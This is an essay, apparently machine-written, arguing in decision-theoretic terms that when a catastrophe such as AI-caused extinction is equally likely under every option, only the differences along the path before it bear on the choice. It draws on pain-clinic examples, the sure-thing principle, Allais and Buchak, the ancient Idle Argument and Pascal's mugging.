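# Why the path to a catastrophe carries decisive weight when the catastrophe is judged unavoidable

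## The argument and the ideas it needs

The path argument is a claim in decision theory and ethics about how to choose when a catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does. According to the argument, if human extinction is equally certain under every option, only what happens before it can be a reason to choose one option over another. Many people have the opposite intuition, that certain doom makes everything before it trivial. The question has some practical interest because a number of AI researchers warn that AI could kill everyone, possibly within a decade.

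A hypothetical government can either spend a fund on pain clinics across the country or keep the money in reserve. Under either policy, humanity will die out in ten years, on the same day and in the same way. Two million people will live with severe, untreated pain for those ten years if the government keeps the money, compared with 200,000 if it opens the clinics. The clinics would therefore spare people 18 million life-years of pain, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. Nobody will survive to spend the reserve. It seems plain that the government should open the clinics, and that the extinction, terrible as it is, is no reason not to.

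An option is anything the chooser could do, which here means opening the clinics or keeping the money. The ending is the catastrophe and everything lost after it, including all the generations who would otherwise have lived. The path is everything before the ending, including how well people live, who dies early, who suffers injustice and how people treat one another. Doom here means human extinction, though some writers also use the word for other outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control to AI.

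Most choices have uncertain outcomes. Decision theorists usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, so by that measure it beats a programme certain to save 50. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies this reasoning to disasters in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's examples are dangers that somebody could have averted. The captain of the Titanic could have slowed down, and NASA could have postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. A huge loss carries weight in such a choice because one of the options makes it less likely.

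A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to doom, and it means little without a time span and conditions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) applies the term to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI, if it arrives, would lead to outcomes such as extinction. A p(doom) is a forecast, so someone could put it at 95% and still believe that a treaty would halve it. For the path argument, doom is unavoidable only when its probability is the same under every option open to the chooser.

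### The two arguments as premises

The intuition that doom makes the present trivial is the collapse argument. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Human extinction is certain, or close to it.
2. Extinction is a far greater loss than any harm people suffer, or any benefit they enjoy, in the years before it.
3. When one loss dwarfs another, the smaller one is too small to matter in deciding what to do.
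4. So near-term harms and benefits are too small to matter in deciding what to do.

The path argument needs four premises:

1. Every option leads to the same ending.
2. The ending has the same probability under every option.
3. The value of the path is something one can count separately from the ending.
4. The options differ along the path.
5. So only the differences along the path can give a reason to choose one option over another.

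Someone can accept that extinction would be the worst thing ever to happen and still reject the collapse argument. The mistake is in the step about one loss dwarfing another, which compares a near-term harm with the size of the catastrophe instead of with whatever else differs between the options. If two flats in one building both cost £1,500 a month, the rent is no reason to choose one over the other, even though it is by far the largest sum involved in renting either. In the clinic case, the options differ only by 18 million life-years of pain, so dismissing the pain as too small to matter would leave the government with no basis for choosing.

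Each premise of the path argument could be false. The endings differ if one extinction spares the other animals and another kills them too. If the clinics somehow made extinction slightly less likely, the probabilities would differ, and the calculation would again have to include a very large loss. The argument also assumes that the present has value of its own. If relief from pain were good only for what it led to, a shared extinction would leave every path without value and there would be nothing to compare, though few people think this way about their own pain. Finally, if the options are also alike along the path, there is no reason to prefer one to another.

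### Present harms and extinction in the AI debate

Something like the collapse argument now comes up in public debates about AI, mostly because one camp suspects the other of believing it. Researchers in what people loosely call AI ethics work on biased systems, deepfakes, privacy and AI's energy use, while those in AI safety work mainly on preventing AI from taking over or killing everyone.

Critics on the ethics side complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which Price criticises at length, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that AI carries many real risks but thinks constant attention to the end of the world has made the situation worse. Marx (2026), in *Big AI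 Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), called the extinction claims overblown and described regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the rules that should restrain them. All of these critics doubt that extinction is coming, so they don't accept the first premise of the collapse argument and don't address what would follow if doom were certain.

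Prominent people on the safety side tend not to call present harms trivial. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who ranked the replacement of humans by smarter machines as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination but added that these "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström, whose own sympathies are with AI safety, expected to find both camps telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the charge that the warnings are a ploy to distract from near-term harms, replying that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

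Whether the crowding-out happens is a factual question. Häggström points out that more attention to extinction takes attention from other AI problems if the total is fixed, but it might also increase the total. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than existential harm throughout. In one of the three experiments, the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, at the edge of statistical significance after correction, but the larger experiment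 that followed did not reproduce the drop.

That is decent evidence about opinions just after reading a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as still open. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at politics more directly. They broke the complaint into four supposed effects of extinction talk:

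- more hype and investment
- tech executives dominating policy discussions while pushing for self-regulation
- companies steering public debate toward the future
- politicians legislating for future AI

They judged the complaint largely unsupported, partly because California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accepted that some distraction is possible. Their judgment is not neutral, since Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development.

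Both sides of a dispute about attention think present harms matter. The collapse argument is more radical, because it implies that present harms would not count even if attention were unlimited. Journalists have described people who seem to live by this argument. The essay *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, citing the reporter Matteo Wong, describes believers in imminent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) for whom politics and the economy are "essentially irrelevant".

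In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong (2025) also relays a remark that sounds like the collapse argument. Nate Soares, who leads an organisation that works to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, said that if you are driving toward a cliff, it is silly to talk about seat belts. He was talking about AI companies' safety measures, which he finds wholly inadequate, and not about bias or misinformation. His analogy also assumes that the car has brakes, because talk of seat belts is silly when it uses up time in which the driver could stop. Soares was about to publish a book to raise the alarm, so he presumably thinks stopping is still possible. If the brakes had failed and the car were certain to go over the cliff, seat belts would be just as useless, but it would matter a good deal whether the passengers spent the rest of the drive in pain.

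### The cancer patient

The path argument has no known originator. The nearest informal version is *Enter the WorldsEnd* (Choudhary, 2024), posted in March 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI risk. It announces a movement whose members accept that superintelligence will end the human race before 2050 and set out to make the most of the years that remain. They do not save for retirement, and they try to avoid repaying debts to institutions, though not to people who would suffer for it. They also give up on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, because they think success would take a miracle. The post compares their choice to that of a cancer patient with a 1% chance of living five years, who might refuse a harsh treatment that would raise the chance to 1.5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post gives the opposite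 advice, urging people to keep improving even near-hopeless odds.

The patient's refusal is reasonable, but it differs in kind from the choice about the clinics because the treatment changes the odds of survival. The patient gives up half a percentage point of survival chance for better months, and another patient with the same illness could sensibly accept the treatment. For humanity, half a percentage point means 40 million lives in expectation out of eight billion, before counting anyone not yet born. The case of a hospice patient whose death no treatment can prevent or delay is much closer to the path argument. The nurses relieve the pain, and nobody thinks the relief pointless just because the patient will die anyway.

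Choudhary told commenters that the post was an early April Fools' joke, though it reflected "a little bit of my hopelessness" about alignment. But the replies raise real objections. One reader would endorse the movement if it had a plan for the case where 2051 arrives, humanity still exists, and the reader is homeless and deep in debt. Another asked for the value calculations, and suspected that it is best to prepare for a continued future even if the odds of one are poor. Choudhary answered that people don't choose by raw expected value, since almost everyone would take a million over a 0.1% chance of ten billion, even though the gamble has ten times the expected value. That is probably right about money, because each extra billion benefits its owner less than the one before. It is far from obvious that the same reasoning applies to lives, since the last person saved has as much to lose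 as the first.

Which of these cases applies depends on whether the ending is really the same under every option. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, told Wong that today's shortcomings in AI could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow". If so, a policy aimed at present harms may also change the odds of a catastrophe, and options that seem to share an ending may not. If the catastrophe is only likely, some chance of survival remains, and the options may differ in how large they make that chance and in what they leave to the survivors, who might need the reserve that nobody was expected to spend.

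## Why an ending shared by every option drops out of the comparison

Suppose that humanity really will die out on the same day whether the government opens the clinics or keeps the money. Suppose also that an option is worth the value of its path plus the value of its ending. The comparison then takes three lines:

value of clinics = path with clinics + ending

value of reserve = path with reserve + ending

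difference = path with clinics − path with reserve

The ending appears once in each of the first two lines, so subtracting one line from the other removes it, however bad the ending is.

Suppose a life-year of severe pain and a life-year never lived each count as a loss of one unit. That exchange rate is debatable, but a different one wouldn't change the point. The clinics leave 2 million life-years of pain, while keeping the money leaves 20 million. If extinction kills eight billion people who would each have lived another 40 years on average, the loss is 320 billion life-years. That figure excludes everyone who would have been born later, so the second row of the table makes the ending a thousand times worse.

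| Loss from the ending | Total loss with clinics | Total loss with reserve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 million | 320,002 million | 320,020 million | 18 million |
| 320,000,000 million | 320,000,002 million | 320,000,020 million | 18 million |

The clinics come out ahead by 18 million life-years in both rows. Only the gap's share of the total changes, falling from about 0.006% to a thousandth of that.

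The collapse argument relies on this proportion, but the choice between the clinics and the reserve depends on the gap. The proportion is also arbitrary, because in standard decision theory utility (a number for how desirable an outcome is) has no natural zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 describe the traveller's preferences exactly as well as utilities of 1, 4 and 5. Bangkok has 75% of Cardiff's utility on the first scale and 80% on the second, but these percentages are meaningless. On both scales, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Making a shared ending worse amounts to moving the zero, which changes the proportion between the options' utilities but leaves the gap the same.

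Some ethicists believe in a natural zero, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If they are right, the percentages would mean something, but they still wouldn't help anyone choose.

The size of the extinction doesn't make the relief too small to be worth the effort, if that is what "too small to matter" means. Running the clinics takes staff time and money during the same ten years, and if the size of the extinction reduced the value of the relief, it would reduce the importance of that time and money in the same proportion.

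### The same lives in a larger camp

People seem to value a fixed gain less when a bigger loss surrounds it. In the first study of *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), 54 American undergraduates imagined that they were officials of a small country evaluating several programmes. Two of these would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against a transport programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to 6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20, although most students understood that both would save the same number of people. When the researchers asked where it was better to save the lives, about 44% said the smaller camp and 14% the larger.

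The second study had 162 students and produced a much bigger effect. An aircraft carrying water-purification equipment could keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day, whether the camp was small or large. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent the aircraft to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the aircraft would save more people in a small camp.

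Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found few signs that students marked down the large camps out of a reasonable worry that handing out scarce water in a huge, desperate camp would start a riot or spread the disease. Only one student in the first study mentioned riots. In the second, students marked down the large camps just as heavily when nearly everyone there already had water as when hardly anyone did.

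In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two thirds of them demanded more lives when the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median answer was 100.

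In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States, with mixed results. They ran the aircraft study twice and got the original result both times. They ran the 4,500-refugee study three times and got the reverse each time, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion. Their possible explanations include whether people evaluate the options separately or together.

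The effect isn't universal, but the version that held up is the more relevant one here, because people in the aircraft study rated each rescue by itself. Someone who dismisses a near-term harm because extinction is coming is usually looking at that harm by itself too. Seeing the options together seems to help. When the students in the third study saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most preferred the one that saved the most. These findings help explain why such a simple mistake is so tempting, but they don't refute the collapse argument. An argument can be sound even if people like it for bad reasons, and findings about refugee camps may not apply to extinction.

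### When extinction is shared in only some possible states

Now suppose that extinction has a 90% probability under both policies. Each policy's expected value then includes the value of extinction multiplied by 0.9. This term is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison, as before.

Using expected value, however, means assuming that an option's worth in some states of the world does not depend on what happens in the others. The statistician Leonard Savage built this into his theory of choice in 1954 as the sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains as ignoring, when comparing two options, the states in which they have identical consequences. Savage's example was a businessman considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew one candidate would win, and would also buy if he knew the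 other would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. According to WordDisk's *Sure thing principle*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl identified a further condition, that the purchase must not affect who wins.

The French economist Maurice Allais found choices that break the principle. In his example, a lottery has 100 tickets, and each person makes two separate choices between a safe option and a risky one.

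| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Second choice, safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. In one early test cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 17 of 29 people did. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) mentions a study that used health outcomes instead of money, in which 14 of 38 people did the same.

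No set of utilities makes these choices fit expected utility theory. Let u(1) be the utility of $1 million, u(5) that of $5 million and u(0) that of nothing. Taking the safe option in the first choice means that 0.11 × u(1) is greater than 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0). Taking the risky option in the second means that 0.11 × u(1) is smaller than that same sum. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. If it is reasonable to choose this way, an outcome that both options share can affect which of them is better. A defender of the collapse argument might hope to use this to bring extinction back into the comparison.

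The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks these choices can be rational. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability, but Buchak's theory, described in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, because a 10% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.01.

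With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the safe option in the first choice is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The theory therefore ranks the safe option higher in the first choice and the risky one higher in the second, which matches the choices Allais described.

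Now let tickets 1 to 89 mean extinction, with a utility of −D, and leave the other tickets as they are.

safe option = −D + 0.0121 × (D + 1)

risky option = −D + 0.0121 × D + 0.02

D cancels out, so the risky option is better by 0.0079 whether D is a thousand or a trillion. In Buchak's theory, a shared outcome can affect the choice by being better or worse than the other outcomes, which is why changing the prize for tickets 1 to 89 from $1 million to nothing reverses the preference. But once extinction is the worst outcome under every option, and equally likely under each, making it even worse doesn't affect the choice.

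The same result holds for functions other than p². Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, studied the wider family of theories that includes Buchak's. They proved that these theories satisfy the sure-thing principle when the possible states rank in the same order under every option involved, and that changing an outcome two options share then leaves the gap between them the same. Allais's lotteries don't meet this condition, but if extinction is already at the bottom of every ranking, making it worse doesn't change the order.

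Caution can even increase the weight of the path, because a cautious person gives more weight to the worst case, including how people live in it. With a 90% chance of extinction, expected value multiplies any difference between the paths in the doomed states by 0.9. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² multiplies it by 1 − 0.1², or 0.99.

Philosophers still dispute whether breaking the sure-thing principle is rational. Briggs (2015) objects in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that a series of choices can leave people who break it with a plan that does worse than some available alternative however things turn out. Buchak answers that the Allais choices reflect an intelligible concern with how badly things might go. The path argument doesn't depend on who is right, because the size of a shared extinction drops out of the comparison under either theory.

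### Whether the path and the ending add up

The subtraction assumed that the value of a whole history is the sum of its parts. The students' ratings suggest this could be false, because each further death may add less badness than the one before. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, says that people do judge this way, and calls the result incoherent. If this way of judging were correct, the gap between the clinics and the reserve would shrink as the ending got worse, but it would never reach zero. So long as more suffering is worse than less, 320,020 million is a greater loss than 320,002 million on any such scale, and when the ending is certain the government needs only the ranking. The view is also hard to believe as ethics, because it implies that a murder is less bad if it happens during a massacre.

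G. E. Moore raised a deeper difficulty in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that some wholes, which he called organic unities, have a value different from the sum of the values of their parts. Awareness of a beautiful object was his example. He thought it had great value, although an object nobody sees has little and bare awareness has little too. If a human history is an organic unity, its value needs a further term for how the path and the ending go together. Call this term the fit:

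difference = path with clinics − path with reserve + fit with clinics − fit with reserve

The ending's own value still drops out, but the ending might now influence the choice through the fit. That is a gap in the simple derivation, and I doubt anyone can close it by algebra alone. However, the collapse argument works only if the fit exactly offsets the path difference in every choice anyone makes before the end. Suppose a coming extinction made each year of relief from pain worth a fifth less. The clinics would still come out ahead by 14.4 million life-years. It is also unclear why the fit should favour neglect, since many people think comfort matters more, if anything, when someone is dying. Moore held that a part keeps its own value inside a whole, so on his view the relief would be worth as much as ever, and any value from the fit would be added to that.

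An ending can change the worth of what came before it. The philosopher David Velleman compared two people whose marriages go badly for ten years. One divorces and remarries happily, while the other's marriage recovers, partly because of what the couple learned from their troubles. Velleman thought the second life goes better even if the later years are equally happy, because the bad years contributed to the later happiness. Extinction would presumably change the worth of what came before it on a large scale. Samuel Scheffler has argued that many ordinary activities would lose much of their value for us if humanity had no future.

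The reply to the story objection is to count the ending's effect on earlier projects when valuing the path. A government with ten years left, choosing between pain clinics and a cathedral that takes fifty years to build, should count the cathedral for much less than usual. Knowing about the ending may well change its decision. But the cathedral loses value because nobody will finish it, and that loss would be the same if extinction meant losing a thousand times as many life-years. Pain relief is worth having even if nothing comes of it later. The objection therefore gives a reason to prefer some uses of the last ten years over others, but it doesn't make them all trivial.

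### An infinitely bad ending

Subtraction does fail if the ending is infinitely bad. Each option is then worth minus infinity, whatever happens on the path. Subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity has no defined value, so the totals no longer show any difference between the clinics and the reserve. This is the best mathematical case for the collapse argument, and it might appeal to someone who thinks humanity would otherwise have lasted forever.

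If extinction counts as an infinite loss, a 1% chance of it has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does a 99% chance. By this reasoning, reducing the risk from 99% to 1% would be pointless, which surely no one impressed by the badness of extinction wants to conclude. The problem comes from calculating each option's total expected value before comparing the options.

The alternative is to match each part of one future with the same part of the other, then add up the differences. The first ten years differ by 18 million life-years of pain. After that, every lost year in one future has an identical lost year in the other, so those differences are all zero and the total stays at 18 million. Infinite cases are known to give different answers depending on how the parts are matched, for instance by person instead of by date. Here the endings are identical, so there is an obvious way to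 match them, and all the non-zero differences fall in the first ten years.

Someone might instead avoid infinite numbers and say that preventing extinction has absolute priority over reducing pain, however much pain there is. This is a coherent way to rank outcomes, and it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. If extinction is equally certain with or without the clinics, a government that ranks outcomes this way has to compare the pain, and should still open the clinics.

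## The difference between a likely ending and one that no choice can change

The clinics were a better choice than the reserve because extinction was equally likely under both policies. The size of that probability didn't matter. People who talk about doom often treat a high p(doom) as if it showed that nothing can be done.

Suppose that instead of keeping the money, the government could spend it on a programme meant to prevent the extinction. Let q be the probability of survival and S the value of survival, meaning how much better it is that humanity survives than that it does not. If the path is worth the same whether or not extinction follows, each option is worth its path, plus q × S, plus a constant that is the same for both. Subtracting one option from the other gives:

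advantage of clinics = path with clinics − path with prevention − Δq × S

Δq, the survival effect, is the amount by which the prevention programme raises the probability of survival. The probability itself no longer appears, so the comparison is the same at 50% as at 99%.

| Doom with clinics | Doom with prevention | Survival effect | What separates the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | none | the path alone |
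| 50% | 50% | none | the path alone |
| 99% | 98% | 1 percentage point | the path and 1% of the value of survival |
| 50% | 49% | 1 percentage point | the path and 1% of the value of survival |

The second row could describe an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth and that nobody can deflect. The prevention programme does nothing to increase the chance of survival, so the government should open the clinics (assuming the survivors would be equally well off either way). In the third row doom is almost certain, but prevention raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. For eight billion people with 40 years left each, that comes to an expected 3.2 billion life-years, while the clinics would spare people 18 million life-years of pain, so prevention is easily the better choice. How small the effect could get before the clinics became the better choice depends on how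 much survival is worth.

The LessWrong post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that priorities would hardly change if the probability of doom were anywhere between 1% and 99%. In the discussion below it, one participant agreed that the useful thing to know is how much people can change the probability, and estimated that lowering it from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. That is true only of the second change, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. But each change adds nine percentage points and is therefore worth 0.09 × S, where S is the value of survival, so the participant was right that the starting point doesn't matter.

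The probability of doom does matter when a measure removes a fixed share of the risk. A treaty that cuts the risk by a third raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points if the probability of doom is 90%, but by only one point if it is 3%. Another participant, who works on setting priorities, said that reliable estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars of risk reduction, partly because they affect whether it makes sense to race to build advanced AI. That seems fair, but the estimates would help by letting people work out what each option changes.

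Only a p(doom) of exactly 100% rules out, by itself, any influence over the outcome. A person's p(doom) is the average of the probabilities of doom under each course of action people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take it. The average can reach 100% only if doom is certain under every course of action that has any chance of happening. Suppose someone thinks that a treaty would remove the danger completely, that doom is certain without one, and that governments have a 1% chance of signing. That person's p(doom) is 99%, but it is that high only because they doubt governments will sign, so it is hardly a reason for governments not to sign.

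### The Idle Argument

Philosophers in antiquity knew a version of this mistake as the Idle Argument. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. A sick man reasons as follows:

1. If it is my fate to recover, I will recover whether or not I call a doctor.
2. If it is my fate not to recover, I will not recover whether or not I call a doctor.
3. One or the other is my fate.
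4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero says philosophers called the argument idle because anyone who gave in to it would never do anything. It doesn't need fate, since a sick man could equally begin it with "if it has always been true that I will recover". The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) generalises the first step to any future event and any related action. A present-day version would be that if AI is going to kill everyone, trying to prevent it is a waste of time, and if it isn't, trying is unnecessary.

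The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied in the third century BC by dividing facts into simple and complex ones. If Socrates is going to die on a certain day whatever he does, that is a simple fact. But Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. These facts are complex, because fate has to include the means as well as the result. The sick man's recovery may be complex too, because he may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* calls this reply exactly right. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) notes that actions plainly influence events, since nobody can get divorced without getting married first.

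The path argument works for an ending like the date of Socrates' death, but not for one like the sick man's illness, even if he is very ill.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, objected that if earlier causes bring about everything, they also bring about the call to the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. Since something clearly is in our power, he concluded that fate does not govern everything. This is a serious problem about free will, and Chrysippus's reply doesn't solve it. But it doesn't support giving up on preventing extinction in order to open clinics, because if universal causation took away our power to prevent extinction, it would also take away our power to open clinics.

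### The air-raid shelter

The argument became popular again in London during the Second World War, as Michael Dummett recalled in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). People said that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't. When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter, a fatalist points out that a bomb will either kill them or not. If it will, the shelter won't help, and if it won't, the shelter is unnecessary.

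In his answer to the fatalist, Dummett accepts the step from "you will survive" to "if you stay out of the shelter, you will survive". Logicians often use "if" in a way that allows this step, because they count such a sentence as false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. But suppose the person does go to the shelter. Then "you stay out of the shelter" is false, so "if you stay out of the shelter, you will die" is also true. Dummett counts the shelter as effective when both that sentence and "if you go to the shelter, you will survive" are true. The fatalist's argument doesn't rule this out, and the person may survive because they go to the shelter.

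In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Justin Bledin assigns probabilities and values to the same scene. A large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely. The large bomb kills you wherever you are, while the small one kills you only if you stay at the supper table. Surviving is worth 100, dying is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1 for the inconvenience.

shelter = (−101 + 99 + 99) ÷ 3 = 32.3

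supper = (−100 − 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = −33.3

The case for the shelter comes entirely from the small bomb. Suppose the large bomb has a 90% chance and the other two outcomes have 5% each. Death is at least 90% likely whatever you do, but the shelter is worth −81 and supper −90, so the shelter is still the better choice. If the small bomb is impossible and the large one stays at 90%, supper is better by 1, because the bother of going to the shelter is the only difference left. The fatalist is then right about the shelter, and it makes sense to care about how good the supper is.

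Bledin accepts that you are better off at supper if you are going to die, and also if you are going to live, but he denies that you are therefore better off at supper. A puzzle about cats helps to show why. One grandmother has two orange cats and a grey one, another has two grey cats and an orange one, and one of the six has gone missing. The missing cat is more likely to be orange if it belonged to the first grandmother, and more likely to be grey if it belonged to the second. So whoever owned it, one colour is more likely than the other, but the two are equally likely to anyone who doesn't know whose cat it was. How likely something is, or which choice is better, depends on what you know when you choose, and in the air raid you don't know whether you will die.

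The student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same mistake about an exam, reasoning that studying is wasted effort if she will pass and also wasted if she will fail. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a similar case:

| | Pass | Fail | Chance of passing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 | 90% | 0.1 |
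| Don't study | 5 | −2 | 20% | −0.6 |

Not studying looks better in both of the first two columns, but studying has the higher expected utility because it makes passing so much more likely. Comparing options column by column is safe only if the options don't affect which column comes true. Jeffrey and Pearl attached this condition to the sure-thing principle. So even if the clinics do better under both "doom" and "survival", we can't conclude that they are the better choice without first checking that prevention has no effect on survival.

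### The probability of making a difference

People who want to work on AI risk can make the opposite mistake. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. Some critics think that working on AI safety is like handing over the wallet, and some defenders reply that it can't be, because p(doom) is high. In an April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) says both groups are wrong.

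In the post's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying. He replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. This is obviously a bad reason to pay him, since you can't infer from the 50% whether giving him your wallet would change anything. Your decision should depend on the probability that paying him averts a doom that would otherwise have happened.

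Thornley thinks this probability is high enough in the case of AI, because the situation is still very open and you are "at most like 4 degrees of separation from the big players", such as presidents and the heads of AI companies. This part of the post is less convincing, because if almost everyone is that close to a president, being close doesn't show that any particular person has much influence. A message can also fail at every step. If each person had a 1% chance of persuading the next, the message would have a one in 100 million chance of getting through four steps. That would still save 80 of eight billion lives in expectation, but only if the president's decision were enough to prevent the catastrophe.

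Taking such small chances seriously isn't automatically absurd. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. Airline pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never see. A pilot who skipped a session would probably get away with it, but nobody thinks the pilots who attend are being fooled.

The best objection in the comments on Thornley's post is that a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. Most people in AI safety apparently believe that some of the field's respected projects make doom more likely, but they disagree about which ones. A person's survival effect is therefore their chance of averting doom minus their chance of causing it. Someone with three chances in a million of averting doom and two in a million of causing it has a survival effect of one in a million,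 and could easily be wrong about whether it is positive or negative.

Others thought Thornley was attacking a straw man. One commenter said that everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety already thought the chance of helping was too low. Another said that people usually cite a high p(doom) when discussing what society should do, where it is reasonable to assume that strong action could reduce the risk. The discussion ended in partial agreement. A high p(doom) plausibly implies that the world, or the US government, has a good chance of averting doom, but not that a single person does.

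### One person, one company and all governments

An ending can therefore be unavoidable for one chooser and avoidable for another. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may be replaced by someone equally good, and then the resignation has no effect on survival. If the whole company stops, its rivals may build the same system a little later, so the company might only delay the ending. If all the governments with large computing centres acted together, they could probably stop everyone from building it. We can't infer what governments can change from what the engineer can change, or the reverse.

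But a small actor can also try to influence larger ones. The engineer can testify to a parliament, and a single government can propose a treaty. An ending is unavoidable for the engineer only if such attempts would also leave its probability unchanged.

Small contributions can also add up. One commenter imagined a huge number of people each handing over a wallet, where each wallet makes a tiny difference but together they make heaven certain. If they all followed a principle of keeping their wallets, everyone would go to hell. In a less extreme case, suppose that a campaign of 10,000 people would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Each campaigner would add one in a million to that chance on average, or 8,000 expected lives saved.

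The average can mislead, though. If 9,000 campaigners would have achieved just as much, the last thousand added nothing. Similarly, a vote changes an election's result only if the other votes are tied or nearly so. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explains why voting can still be worthwhile for people who care about others. The chance of deciding an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the total benefit of a better government grows in the same proportion, so the expected benefit need not shrink. Joining a campaign to prevent a catastrophe can be worthwhile for a similar reason if you don't know whether it already has enough members.

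### When many people reason alike

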